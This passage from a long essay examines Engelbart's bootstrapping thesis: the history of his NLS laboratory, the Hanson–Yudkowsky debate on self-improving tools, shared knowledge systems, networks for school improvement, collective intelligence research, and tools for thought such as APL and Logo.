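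Engelbart hoped that tools would multiply the labour too. If N people each become Q times as effective, L equals N·Q and φ becomes 1 + λ − β. Exponential growth then requires λ to equal β, so that the extra effective labour exactly offsets the growing difficulty of the work. If λ were 0.7 and β were 0.9, for example, φ would be 0.8 and Q would grow as the fifth power of time. That growth would be impressive for decades and would never stop, which fits Engelbart's expectation of continuing improvement, but each doubling would take longer than the last.

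The length of each round matters as well. A team that improves by 10 per cent per round becomes about 2.6 times as effective in ten years if a round takes a year, and about 6.7 times if it takes six months. Engelbart meant C to shorten the improvement cycle, so C could make exponential growth considerably faster. However, people need time to try out a tool and learn to use it, so the cycle cannot shrink to nothing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that a process that proceeds in separate rounds cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the length of a round shrinks towards zero.

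### The step that nobody improves

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in the 1960s that speeding up part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

and it can never exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. This is Amdahl's law. The limit of just under seven on the gain from clerical help in Licklider's time log is an instance of it.

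The law also applies inside an improvement loop. Suppose each of the aircraft manufacturer's improvement projects takes ten months, of which programming takes four. Deciding what to build, testing it and training people take the other six. Doubling the speed of programming saves two months, doubling it again saves one month, and a third doubling saves half a month. Measured in months saved, k is 0.5, even though the programmers double their speed every time. Even instant programming would leave six months of work, making the whole project about 1.67 times as fast.

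This is a problem for the plan to augment programmers first, because a research group also has to work out what is worth programming. It is also the best argument for Engelbart's insistence on changing tools, methods and training together. If the C team halved the other six months as well as the programming time, the project would take five months instead of eight.

Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same, whereas Licklider's experience suggests that better tools would also change which projects the manufacturer attempts. But the new projects will speed up the next round only if they help people choose, test and learn.

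## What happened when Engelbart's laboratory used its own tools?

Engelbart could begin trying his plan in 1963, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) started funding his group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). In *Toward Integrated, Evolutionary Office Automation Systems*, Engelbart (1978) counted twelve years of continuous ARPA support, with more money from NASA, the Air Force and the Navy. The group became the Augmentation Research Center (ARC) and had about 30 people by 1969. In *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, Bardini and Friedewald (2002) reconstructed the laboratory's decline from interviews and its own electronic files. ARC's staff did their daily work with the tools they built, which makes it the closest thing we have to a real trial of the bootstrapping thesis.

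### Working inside NLS

The laboratory's main product was the oN-Line System, or NLS, which the staff used to write, program and plan. Every NLS file was an outline, usually made up of paragraphs that could have other paragraphs nested under them. A reader could display only the top levels, or only the first line of each paragraph, so that a long report read like a table of contents. Links led to an exact place in another file. By the early 1970s, the screen could show up to eight windows.

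The staff kept their source code in the same kind of file. They wrote NLS in L-10, their own programming language, and the L-10 compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) read NLS files directly, so a programmer could fold up a long program and browse it as a writer browses a report. This put Engelbart's loop in place, since anyone who improved the editor also improved the tool for writing its next version. The laboratory's 1967 report, *Study for the Development of Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques*, lists an Air Force contract to study ways of organising program design documents.

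*A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes a computer that served twelve display stations by time-sharing, switching between users so quickly that each seemed to have the machine to themselves. They all shared roughly 200 kilobytes of main memory.

Users pointed at text with a mouse, which the engineer Bill English first built in 1964, according to SRI's *The computer mouse and interactive computing*. The other hand could rest on a keyset, a row of five keys that the user pressed singly or together. Five keys give 31 combinations, enough for the alphabet. A trained user could point with one hand and enter commands with the other, without reaching for the ordinary keyboard.

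English, Engelbart and their colleague Berman (1967) compared the mouse with a light pen, a tablet and two kinds of joystick, measuring pointing times and error rates. Card, English and Burr (1978) summarised the result as showing that the mouse was fastest. Engelbart went further in a recollection reproduced by Ohio State University, saying that the mouse "won in every category" although nobody had used one before. He also remembered that only five or six people were involved. Card and colleagues later ran their own test, which they wrote up for Xerox as *Evaluation of Mouse, Rate-Controlled Isometric Joystick, Step Keys, and Text Keys*. They controlled for distance, target size and practice together, which the 1967 test had not done.

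The mouse test was the laboratory's clearest measurement of one of its own tools, and it covered a very small ability, selecting something on a screen. The mouse also improved that ability only by a constant factor. It lets people point nearly as fast as hand and eye allow, so a second round of improvement could add little.

On 9 December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated NLS to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He controlled it from the stage while the computer stayed in Menlo Park, some 50 kilometres away. Two leased television links carried the pictures to an 18-foot projection screen. Engelbart edited text and worked on a shared screen with colleagues back at the laboratory. Charles Irby, in *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, remembered being "completely blown away". He cornered Bill English afterwards to offer his help, and later joined the team. The demonstration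 showed that the system worked and that experts could use it fluently, but not whether the team was building tools faster than it had a few years earlier.

### Did the team get faster at building tools?

The Doug Engelbart Institute credits the bootstrapping strategy with "unprecedented results" and suggests that perhaps no comparable laboratory has ever produced more breakthroughs. The list of firsts is impressive, but a high rate of invention isn't evidence of a rising one. A gifted team with a patient sponsor and an almost empty field might have done as well without any feedback from its tools. Even a clear increase in output would have had several possible causes, because the staff had also grown and the laboratory had replaced its computer with a newer one around 1970.

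There is good evidence that people used the tools heavily. From 1970 the staff filed memos, plans and messages in the Journal, a permanent, searchable part of NLS. It collected more than 30,000 entries in five years, or about 16 a day. Bardini and Friedewald judge that it became a powerful way to circulate information and discuss undeveloped ideas, but they are less sure that it ever supported the planning its creators intended.

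The closest thing to an outside assessment of NLS was IBM's 1976 evaluation for the Air Force, which considered the system as an aid to IBM's own programming methods. In the abstract, which Engelbart quotes, IBM concluded that NLS "can contribute positively to improved productivity and product reliability". This conclusion is favourable, but it concerns the system's potential and gives no figure. Even a large gain for IBM's programmers would not have shown that ARC was getting better at making tools.

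The staff could have settled the matter with a fairly simple record of how many hours they needed to build tools of similar difficulty in 1966, 1969 and 1972, how many errors they made, and how much of any time saved went into the next tool. Nobody at the laboratory seems to have kept such a record. The staff had good instruments, but only for studying the software. NLS could log which commands people used and how long they took, and could replay sample sessions. Engelbart had expected the gains to be obvious, and nobody estimated the feedback multiplier, k.

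The limited indirect evidence suggests friction. At a staff meeting in February 1972, people complained that ARC produced "hurried, short-term, make-shift efforts" and then left them in place without redesigning them. Ten years after Engelbart had called for quick and rough scaffolding, some staff felt they were still relying on it. If they were right, part of each round's effort went into coping with the results of the previous one, which would lower k.

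### Why the laboratory stalled

In 1967 Engelbart volunteered to run an information centre for the ARPANET, the ARPA computer network that preceded the Internet. He told his staff afterwards, and they reacted badly. He hoped the network's users would be the next group to take up NLS, after his own team. Many of them wanted a library, and some saw little need for a centre at all. In 1970 and 1971 English and several other veterans left for Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center (PARC).

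Engelbart turned to the human side of the system in 1972. He divided the whole staff into four discussion groups called PODs, with a compulsory weekly meeting of at least two hours. People used the meetings to complain about unclear roles and goals, the surprises Engelbart sprang on them, and the drift from research towards running a service. By July the chairman of the organising committee had written, "Frankly we don't know what the hell is going on." Some of the staff then took up Erhard Seminars Training, a commercial self-awareness course, and Engelbart offered to pay half the fee.

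For the seminar episode, Bardini and Friedewald rely on a thinly fictionalised account by the computer scientist Jacques Vallée. In *Bootstrapping*, a review of Bardini's earlier book on the same history, Bernstein (2024) finds the use of such a source "discomforting" but adds that the group's extensive electronic records support it. The complaints about roles and goals come from dated memos in the Journal, not from Vallée.

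ARPA stopped funding the laboratory in 1974, according to Bardini and Friedewald, or about a year later, according to Engelbart. In 1974 the laboratory began selling NLS as a subscription service, mostly to government clients. SRI sold the system in 1977 to the computing company Tymshare, which renamed it Augment. It passed to McDonnell Douglas in the early 1980s before fading away.

Historians and former colleagues have offered several explanations, but some, such as the long training, explain why NLS failed to spread rather than why its builders failed to accelerate. Larry Tesler, who worked under English at PARC, thought NLS suited its regular users, who mainly revised specifications, source code and other outlines. He doubted that the public would ever use it for letters and memos, because nearly every keystroke or click outside text entry put the system into a different mode. The keyset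 was another obstacle, but users could avoid it because NLS also accepted an ordinary keyboard. These difficulties would discourage newcomers, but ARC's own staff had already learned the system, so the difficulty of learning it can't be the main reason they didn't speed up.

The shared computer at first helped both groups, because everyone's files were on one machine and people could share a document by telling a colleague where to find it. But people also competed for the machine. In late 1973 Elizabeth Feinler, who ran the information centre, complained that the rest of the laboratory treated contributors to the centre as a nuisance and as "system hogs". PARC was by then developing personal computers, which don't slow down when a colleague logs in, but Engelbart still strongly supported time-sharing. The crowding would have slowed the toolmakers along with everyone else, though it is hard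 to tell how much work was lost.

Management probably mattered more. In October 1973 Richard Watson, one of ARC's managers, wrote that the information centre had often been forced to see the network's needs in terms of NLS, and had sometimes misjudged them as a result. He also described how hard it was to do research and run a service on one system, because the researchers needed to keep changing NLS while the clients needed it to stay the same. Bootstrapping creates this problem because a team that uses its own experimental system is affected by every change it makes. Engelbart's leadership made the problem worse. A consultant who interviewed the staff in 1972 reported that relations between Engelbart and everyone else dominated the laboratory more than is usual.

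Lack of money ended the laboratory, but it came too late to explain the earlier trouble. The veterans left first, the quarrels of 1972 followed, and ARPA withdrew after that. But ARPA was already losing patience. Watson reported in January 1972 that people at a network meeting regarded ARC and its information centre as "somewhat of a joke". Simple electronic mail programs had become available on other machines, and nobody outside the laboratory adopted the far more powerful NLS version. Better tools brought in funds for the next round only if somebody outside wanted them, a condition missing from Engelbart's 1962 diagram of the loop.

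The loss of key people and the conflict between research and service seem the most convincing reasons for the stall. They show that the trial went badly, but it remains unknown whether the gains would have compounded in a calmer laboratory.

### Hanson's question and Yudkowsky's answer

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 over whether a small AI project could improve itself fast enough to outpace the rest of the world. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which picks a set of tools that help to improve one another, keeps the best versions to itself, and uses them to make its toolmakers more productive. It continues until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

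Engelbart had come closer to trying it than anyone else Hanson knew of. He had understood very early that computer tools were unusually good at improving one another, had foreseen in detail what they would look like, and had led a skilled team for years. Yet the team "didn't come remotely close to displacing much of anything". As far as Hanson could see, the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

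Hanson doubted that Engelbart had missed some crucial idea, and thought that even traveling forward in time to see modern software would have made little difference. He thought a good tool needs a few key insights and then thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. The memos from ARC fit this view well. For years only the people who had built NLS used it intensively, and when the network's users arrived, the laboratory was slow to learn what they wanted.

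The case is an imperfect test because UberTool keeps its tools to itself, while Engelbart published his ideas, showed them to a thousand professionals and lost some of his best staff to Xerox. He never set out to beat the rest of the world, as both men acknowledged. ARC's failure to pull ahead is therefore weak evidence against compounding. The laboratory's own work did not visibly speed up either, which is stronger evidence, although nobody measured it.

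In a comment on *Recursion, Magic*, an earlier post in the debate, Hanson asked whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10 per cent more productive than one with the tools of 1950. Yudkowsky replied that a bigger figure would not settle anything, and gave the example of an optimising compiler, which rewrites programs so that they run faster. Running the compiler on its own source code may make it 50 per cent faster. But it still applies the same optimisations, so running it on itself again brings no further gain.

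He then argued that Engelbart had overlooked most of the work of thinking. Suppose someone expects a computer to improve writing by 20 per cent because it removes the struggle with the typewriter. If they have overestimated the typewriter's share of the work by a factor of ten, the real improvement is 2 per cent. The rest of the work is finding good arguments and good sentences, which happens in parts of the brain that people cannot observe in themselves and that a text editor does not affect. A programmer may therefore look 20 per cent more productive while becoming only 2 per cent better at the kind of thinking that leads to new tools.

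The factor of ten is Yudkowsky's assumption for the sake of argument, and evidence from the period is mixed. Licklider's time log suggested that preparation, much of it clerical, took up most of his working time. But Engelbart cited figures in 1978 showing that secretaries and typists earned about 6 per cent of American white-collar pay and spent only 30 per cent of their time typing. Their typing therefore accounted for about 2 per cent of white-collar pay. The total share was higher because managers and professionals also wrote, but Engelbart drew much the same conclusion as Yudkowsky would, warning against equating office automation with word processing.

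That warning also points to a gap in Yudkowsky's criticism. He admitted to "reading heavily between the lines" of one paper, and he concentrated on what a better editor could do. Engelbart also wanted changes in methods, training and organisation, but his laboratory found these the hardest to make. Its text editing was years ahead of its time, but its most ambitious experiment in organisation, the PODs, broke down within eight months. Nothing in the record shows that ARC ever affected the hidden labour Yudkowsky described.

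Yudkowsky also argued that a small group's improvements to itself add little to the world's progress. Suppose that a new tool makes a group 50 per cent more productive, and that this leads to a further gain of 10 per cent and then one of 1 per cent. The group ends up about 67 per cent more productive, but if the world outside has a thousand times as many engineers, it will still produce nearly all the progress. The group's improvements also help the group itself less than they appear to. If it creates only 1 per cent of the technology it uses, improving its own work by 50 per cent speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5 per cent.

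ARC's staff designed their own displays and programming language, but they bought their computers from manufacturers with far more engineers and got the operating system for their second machine from another firm. Even if NLS had doubled the speed of their programming, the next generation of computers would not have arrived any sooner.

### Did computing as a whole close the loop?

Some readers of the 2008 debate objected that UberTool does exist, but is much bigger than one company. Engineers all over the world use computers, compilers and the Internet to build better computers, compilers and networks. On this view, Engelbart was right about the loop but underestimated how many people it would take. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He accepted that people routinely use computer tools to create computer tools, and wrote that some of these uses "verge on being repeatable".

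Compilers partly support this reply. Many are written in the language they translate, so the people who write them benefit from each improvement to the language. ARC was planning such a system with PARC in 1973 and expected it to speed up development. Unlike Yudkowsky's compiler, this loop can repeat, because a language that makes programs easier to write also makes the next language easier to write. But someone has to think of each improvement. The compiler shortens the programming but does little to speed up the invention, which would have to get faster for the gains to compound.

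Chip design is a stronger case. Engineers describe a new processor in a specialised language, and software converts the description into an arrangement of transistors, simulates it and checks it for errors. That software runs on the previous generation of processors. Yudkowsky asked how much progress would slow if Intel's engineers had only the computers of ten years earlier, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from ten years ahead. He guessed that the time chips took to double in power, then 18 months, would become about 19 months with the older computers and 17 with the newer ones.

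A former Intel employee who had worked on chip manufacturing disagreed. He reported that engineers relied heavily on simulation, and estimated that the speed of chip design varied almost in proportion to the computing power available. Design times had stayed about the same while chips became hundreds of times more complex, because the computers used to design them had improved just as quickly. Yudkowsky conceded that he hadn't known how much the engineers depended on simulating the physics of their chips. But the former employee also said that developing a new manufacturing process required many physical experiments, most of which faster computers would not speed up.

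Amdahl's law shows how both men could have been partly right. Suppose a new generation of chips takes 18 months, nine for computation and nine for physical work that has to follow it. Computers a hundred times faster would cut the total to just over nine months, and no computer could cut it below nine. Computers a hundred times slower would stretch the nine months of computation to 75 years. In practice the engineers would settle for much simpler designs, but progress would suffer badly. So an industry can depend completely on its own earlier products and still gain only a factor of two from improving them. Readers could not imagine designing a modern chip on old computers, which shows that the loop is closed, but not that k is above 1.

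The industry's feedback loop continued for decades, unlike ARC's. But the industry also drew in people and money from outside throughout that time, as it grew from a few firms into a worldwide business. Some of the progress that looks like feedback from better computers came from having many more engineers.

The gains from this loop were mostly in machine performance. Each generation of chips was faster and held more transistors, which helped engineers design the next. Engineers could eventually design things far beyond their predecessors' abilities, which satisfies the three items about solutions on Engelbart's list of six. The three about comprehension are more doubtful. A circuit that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take around 10^22 years. Engineers therefore rely on software to check designs that nobody could check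 by hand. A good simulation can teach an engineer why a circuit fails, but an engineer working on a processor with billions of transistors understands its overall plan and perhaps one part in detail, and trusts colleagues and software for the rest.

Designers in the 1960s could follow a whole circuit on paper. Their successors use far more powerful machines but have no better brains, and no measurement suggests that each generation's understanding made the next generation's grow faster. In 2008, Yudkowsky doubted that computers had yet improved human thinking as much as the Scientific Revolution had.

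## Did shared knowledge systems make groups more capable?

In 2003 Engelbart argued that computers extend human abilities most when they help people collaborate on problems too large for any one person. Neither one laboratory's editing speed nor one engineer's grasp of a chip tests that claim.

### The parts of the design

Engelbart wanted to raise what he called Collective IQ, which he describes in Landau and Clegg's *The Engelbart Hypothesis* as a community's ability to deal with complex, urgent problems. This includes understanding the problem, finding and choosing solutions, carrying them out, and adjusting when something goes wrong. He suggested measuring how quickly a company notices a threat and how well it responds, but he never produced a scale.

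A group raises its Collective IQ by getting better at what he called CoDIAK, the concurrent development, integration and application of knowledge. "Concurrent" matters because the people on a large project all work at once, and each keeps changing what the others need to know. In his 1992 paper on high-performance organisations, Engelbart sorted the resulting knowledge into three kinds:

- intelligence, which is material from outside, such as research papers and news of suppliers;
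- dialogue records, such as memos, minutes and change requests, with the reasons for decisions;
- knowledge products, such as plans, budgets and specifications.

Most organisations keep the third kind. Engelbart and Engelbart observed that they generally fail to record the trail of decisions behind it.

A dynamic knowledge repository (DKR) holds all three kinds, linked together and continually updated. It can be spread across many organisations, provided that everyone involved can read it, write in it and make new connections. It would run on an open hyperdocument system, "open" because it would work across different makers' products. Engelbart (1995), in *Boosting Our Collective IQ*, wanted every object in the system, from a whole document down to a single character, to have an address that people could read and link to. Readers could also see which later documents cited a passage.

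The people using all this would form a networked improvement community (NIC). The Doug Engelbart Institute's *About Networked Improvement Communities (NICs)* gives medical researchers seeking a cure as an example of an ordinary improvement community. They become a NIC when they also work on improving how they do research, so a NIC is a form of C activity.

### One fault, followed through a repository

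The Doug Engelbart Institute's *About Dynamic Knowledge Repositories* proposes a test for a good DKR. When an old design flaw causes trouble, the team can immediately find the version where the flaw began, the discussion at the time and the alternatives people considered. At the aircraft manufacturer, the flaw might be a cargo-door latch that jams in cold weather.

1. An airline reports three jams below −30°C. The repository's Journal gives the report a catalogue number and notifies the engineers. One of them links it to the data sheet for the latch's grease.
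2. An engineer proposes a different grease and links the proposal to the exact line of the specification. Other links to that line lead to a four-year-old memo, in which the team chose the present grease because it resists salt. A colleague replies that only doors with a new type of seal have jammed.
3. The team labels each contribution as a fact, a hypothesis or evidence, and links each claim to whatever supports or contradicts it. The grease and the seal are now rival explanations. A cold-room test shows that the new seal jams with either grease and the old seal with neither.
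4. The team changes the seal and updates what Engelbart and Engelbart (1994), in *Boosting Collective IQ*, called the "Handbook", a constantly current statement of the project's designs, plans and open issues. The entry links to the test and to the rejected proposal about the grease.
5. Suppliers work from the new entry, and next winter's reports come back as fresh evidence.

Without the old memo, the team might have switched to a grease that corroded the latch. The third step is the most demanding. Landau and Clegg quote Engelbart's point that an argument usually forms a network, because one conclusion may depend on several independent statements, while prose puts them in a single line. He thought keeping these networks in order might require a new profession of "Certified Public Logicians", who would be part accountant and part librarian.

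That would be expensive on a programme with thousands of staff. Engineers would also have little incentive to label their memos, because the benefit would go to a stranger four years later.

### What people built

NLS already had the Journal and precise addresses, and at its peak it ran on more than 20 networked mainframes. But the open standard and the logicians never arrived. In *Dreaming of the Future*, Engelbart (1995) wrote that it pained him that nobody had set an explicit CoDIAK target or explored how NICs could work. Eight years later, he described disaster-relief organisations that still struggled to find and share information across their systems, and he thought the main benefit of computing had yet to come.

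Engelbart also hypothesized that better repositories would raise Collective IQ. He suggested that a dynamic knowledge repository (DKR) could itself show how well a group understands its situation, but this is a risky measure because a group can keep excellent records that few of its members understand or act on.

The World Wide Web gave people links on a huge scale, but a web page doesn't normally show what links to it, and its author can change or delete it at any time. Three later kinds of project came closer to the design. Wikipedia is the best known. Open-source repositories hold software that anyone can inspect and propose changes to. In the Polymath projects, mathematicians collaborate openly on a problem through blogs and a wiki.

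| Feature | Wikipedia | Open-source repositories | Polymath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent history | Every revision | Every accepted change | Dated comments and wiki revisions |
| Discussion tied to an exact passage | Partly, on a separate talk page | Yes, often to a single line | Partly, through numbered comments |
| Maintained statement of current understanding | Yes, the article | Working code, though its documentation often lags | Sometimes, on the wiki |
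| Argument that software can search and rearrange | No | No | No |

Open-source repositories come closest to passing the institute's test. If a fault appeared somewhere in the last 1,000 changes, a programmer can test the middle version, rule out the half of the changes that can't have caused it, and repeat. Finding the change responsible takes about ten tests. Its record usually lists the author and often links to a discussion, but the reasons for the change may be missing if the programmers agreed on it in a chat or a meeting.

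Wikipedia integrates knowledge very well but doesn't develop it, because its rules forbid original research. *Internet Encyclopaedias Go Head to Head* (Giles, 2005) reported that expert reviewers of 42 pairs of articles found an average of about four inaccuracies per Wikipedia article and three per *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article. That was a remarkable result for volunteers, but it concerns the quality of their articles and doesn't show that they became better at solving problems.

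Polymath is a better test because its participants had a problem to solve. In 2009 the British mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns unavoidable patterns in many-dimensional grids. In *Massively Collaborative Mathematics*, Gowers and Nielsen (2009) counted 27 people who wrote about 800 substantive comments in 37 days. By then Gowers thought the core problem was solved.

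A later project set out to improve Yitang Zhang's 2013 proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Its wiki kept a table of the best bound so far and marked unconfirmed entries, much as Engelbart's Handbook would have done. The group reduced the bound to 4,680. James Maynard independently found a different method that gave 600, and the group used it to reach 246. The collaboration was very good at improving a known argument, but the biggest new idea in the reduction from 4,680 to 246 was Maynard's.

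The records can also be useful later. A Polymath project on the Erdős discrepancy problem, a question about patterns in sequences of +1 and −1, stalled without a solution. In 2015 Terence Tao solved the problem using a reduction that the project had worked out, which is the kind of reuse a DKR is meant to support. However, Tao had taken part in the project, so he didn't depend on the archive as a stranger would have. Several other Polymath projects faded away, and nobody compared the projects with equally able mathematicians working without a shared record.

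### Networks of schools

The largest controlled evidence on NICs comes from schools. The Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching adapted Engelbart's idea for education, and the Gates Foundation then spent more than $300 million on 34 networks between 2018 and 2025. RAND's *Evaluation of Networks for School Improvement* (2026) describes networks of about 20 secondary schools, in which each school had a team of teachers and administrators. Most teams were supposed to plan a change, try it, study the results and then adopt, adapt or abandon it. An outside organisation coached the teams and connected them with other schools.

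Musaddiq, Seifert and Schlosser (2026), in *Evaluation of the Networks for School Improvement (NSI) Initiative*, compared students in these schools with similar students elsewhere, up to the schools' fourth year:

| Focus of the network | Gains | No improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 8th grade | Maths scores, from the 37th to the 40th percentile | English, attendance, suspensions |
| 9th grade | Grade average up 0.11 on a 4-point scale; course pass rates up 3 to 4 percentage points | Suspensions |
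| 11th and 12th grades | None on the priority outcomes | Grades, test scores, advanced courses, graduation, college enrolment |
| Applying to college | Financial-aid forms completed, up 3 to 5 percentage points | College enrolment |

The maths gain is about 0.08 standard deviations. RAND calls the positive effects medium-sized and similar to those of other common programmes, such as teacher training. The networks helped with some things but didn't bring the transformation Engelbart hoped for.

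However, the schools only partly carried out the method. AIR's *School-Level Implementation of Continuous Improvement* (2026) examined the teams' own documents and found that schools running cycles started about 3.8 a year and completed 2.4. Only 6 per cent of the schools that reached a decision abandoned an idea. AIR takes this as a sign that the ideas were promising, but it could equally mean that the tests were too weak to rule out bad ones.

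Staff turnover and the variety of the schools' experiments seem to have been bigger obstacles than a lack of software. School leaders gave their systems for recording and sharing lessons an average of 3.02 out of 4. But about a third of team members left between the fourth year and the fifth. At that rate, more than half would leave within two years, taking much of the unwritten knowledge with them. The organiser of one network compared its early years to "the wild west", because schools tried such different things that they could hardly learn from one another. Some networks later gave every school the same few ideas to test, which made the lessons easier to share but left schools less freedom to find something new.

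The networks did improve their own improvement process. The average share of cycles that schools completed rose from 45 per cent in the third year of the grants to 64 per cent in the fifth, although better record-keeping may account for some of the rise. *Evaluation of the Networks for School Improvement Initiative*, a conference summary, describes an earlier analysis that found no effect on 8th-grade maths after two years. The final report found a gain. This change could be an early sign of compounding, but two measurements can't show whether gains were accelerating, and the change could also reflect recovery from the COVID-19 pandemic, which had badly disrupted the first two years.

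Two results bear on whether the network itself helped. AIR's *Evaluation of the Networks for School Improvement (NSI) Initiative* reports that networks with denser connections between schools completed more of their cycles and adopted more of the ideas they tested. This is only a correlation, and well-run schools may find it easier to keep in touch. *Early Impact of Teacher Leaders in a Networked Improvement Community* (2026) made a closer comparison, between maths teachers in one district who all received the same training but only some of whom joined a NIC. Students of the NIC teachers improved significantly more in the second year. The teachers who joined may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that the community helped beyond the training.

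### Do groups have an IQ?

Psychologists have tried to measure something like Collective IQ directly. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, had 699 people work in groups of two to five on short tasks, including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first of two studies, a single statistical factor, which they named c, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in the groups' scores.

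Members' average intelligence correlated only weakly with c, at 0.15. Their skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.26, and groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower on c.

Other researchers disputed both findings. In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed the data and argued that c explained little of the performance on many tasks. They showed that a few groups that made very little effort could produce a similar pattern. In *Smart Groups of Smart People*, Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three new studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups.

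In *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021), Riedl, Kim and colleagues then pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They found good support for a general factor, and concluded that how a group worked together predicted this factor better than the members' individual skill did. The sample is much larger, but Woolley was one of the researchers and much of the data came from the same circle of researchers. It now seems fairly likely that some general factor exists, but much less certain that it is independent of individual intelligence.

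Even if the c factor were well established, it would give Engelbart limited support, because the studies observed small groups working for a few hours without any store of knowledge from earlier work. They show that some groups do better than others, but not whether a repository would raise a group's score or whether one gain would lead to another.

### AI and the supply of contributions

A repository stays current only if people keep adding to it, and language models have given them less reason to. The largest change has been at Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. In *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared activity there with activity on Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less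 useful at the time. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 per cent relative to these sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. The quality of the remaining posts hardly changed, which suggests that the site lost good questions as well as repetitive ones.

The site received fewer than 4,000 new questions in December 2025, according to its public data, compared with more than 200,000 a month at its peak in 2014. AI can't explain the whole fall, because the decline began years before ChatGPT and many users had complained of unfriendly moderators.

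Wikipedia has lost much less. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by roughly 8 per cent in a year, and warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) found that, among new and popular articles, those that resembled ChatGPT's answers lost more edits and readers than those that didn't.

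AI has also made contributions to open-source software too easy to produce. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, ended its cash rewards for reports of security flaws after a flood of worthless AI-written ones. Yet a few months earlier, curl's developers had fixed around 50 faults from a list that one researcher had compiled with AI tools. The list was more useful because the researcher had sorted the findings before sending them, instead of leaving that work to a handful of volunteers.

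AI could reduce this burden by doing some of the labelling and linking that Engelbart wanted from his logicians. But a programmer who solves a problem in a private conversation with a chatbot usually leaves no shared record to label or link, so the next person with the same problem has to start again.

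## What did later tools for thought achieve?

Engelbart's only experiment on whether tools change thought was writing with a pencil tied to a brick. There is now much better evidence, because later designers built notations, languages and programs that people used for years, mostly on their own.

### APL

Kenneth Iverson, a Canadian mathematician, began devising the notation that became APL at Harvard in the 1950s, and IBM turned it into a working programming language in the 1960s. In *Notation as a Tool of Thought*, his 1979 Turing Award lecture, Iverson argued that mathematical notation is good to reason with but machines can't run it, while most programming languages can be run but are poor to reason with. He wanted APL to serve both purposes.

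In APL, ⍳5 produces the list 1 2 3 4 5, and +/ adds up the list that follows it, so +/⍳5 is 15. Someone who understands this can guess that ×/⍳5 multiplies the same numbers and gives 120. Iverson considered this "suggestivity" a mark of good notation.

The notation also helps with proofs. The symbol ⌽ reverses a list, and adding 1 2 3 4 5 to its reverse gives 6 6 6 6 6. Both lists have the same sum, so each adds up to half of 5 × 6, or 15. With n in place of 5, the same steps prove that the first n whole numbers add up to n(n+1)/2. Each line of the proof is also a program that the reader can run.

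Mathematicians knew this proof long before APL, so the notation made it shorter and easier to test but did not make it possible. Iverson relied on worked examples like this one and did not compare APL users with people using ordinary notation. APL won devoted users in finance and insurance, but it needed special symbols, and its dense one-line programs were hard for others to read. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called it "a mistake, carried through to perfection".

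### The Dynabook and Logo

In 1972 Alan Kay, a computer scientist at Xerox PARC, proposed the Dynabook, a notebook-sized computer on which children would write, draw, compose music and program. Nobody could build one with the components of the time, so his group tried out its software, the Smalltalk language, on a desktop machine. Kay wanted a medium that would allow new kinds of thought, as writing had. In *Tools for thought*, an essay on how such inventions happen, Matuschak (2021) quotes Kay's preferred measure of progress, "Sistine-Chapel-Ceilings/lifetime".

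Some of the children who tried Smalltalk built impressive things, including a drawing program, but Kay later decided that these successes were less general than they had seemed. When he taught the language to adults who had never programmed, they got stuck on a small filing system that he had expected them to manage. He counted 17 non-obvious ideas in his own solution. Besides knowing the language, the adults needed a stock of ideas about what to do with it.

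Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, hoped that children could find such ideas for themselves. In 1967 he helped create Logo, a programming language for children. In its best-known form, the child steers a "turtle" that draws a line as it moves. Moving the turtle forward 100 steps and turning it right 90 degrees, four times, draws a square. Moving it forward one step and turning it one degree, 360 times, draws something very close to a circle. The child has described a curve by how sharply it bends at each point, which is a central idea of differential geometry. Papert also believed that children who had to spell out every step for a computer would learn about their own thinking.

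Pea and Kurland (1984), in *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills*, tested whether Logo made children better at planning. They thought it very plausible that programming can discipline thinking if teachers also teach the thinking skills. But they tested Papert's stronger claim, that programming will discipline thinking through the child's own exploration, because the schools they knew took it seriously and gave little direct instruction.

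Their first study involved 32 children at a private school in Manhattan, half aged 8 or 9 and half aged 11 or 12. Half of each age group learned Logo, in classes where pupils averaged about 30 hours of programming over the year. Each child used a classroom map to try to plan the shortest route for doing six chores, such as watering the plants and washing the tables. The best plans split up the chores and grouped the parts by place, so that the child washed a table and pushed in its chairs on the same visit. The children did the task twice, four months apart. They improved with practice and age, but the programmers' routes were not significantly shorter than the other children's. A second study the next year, in which children directed a robot on a screen, found no benefit either.

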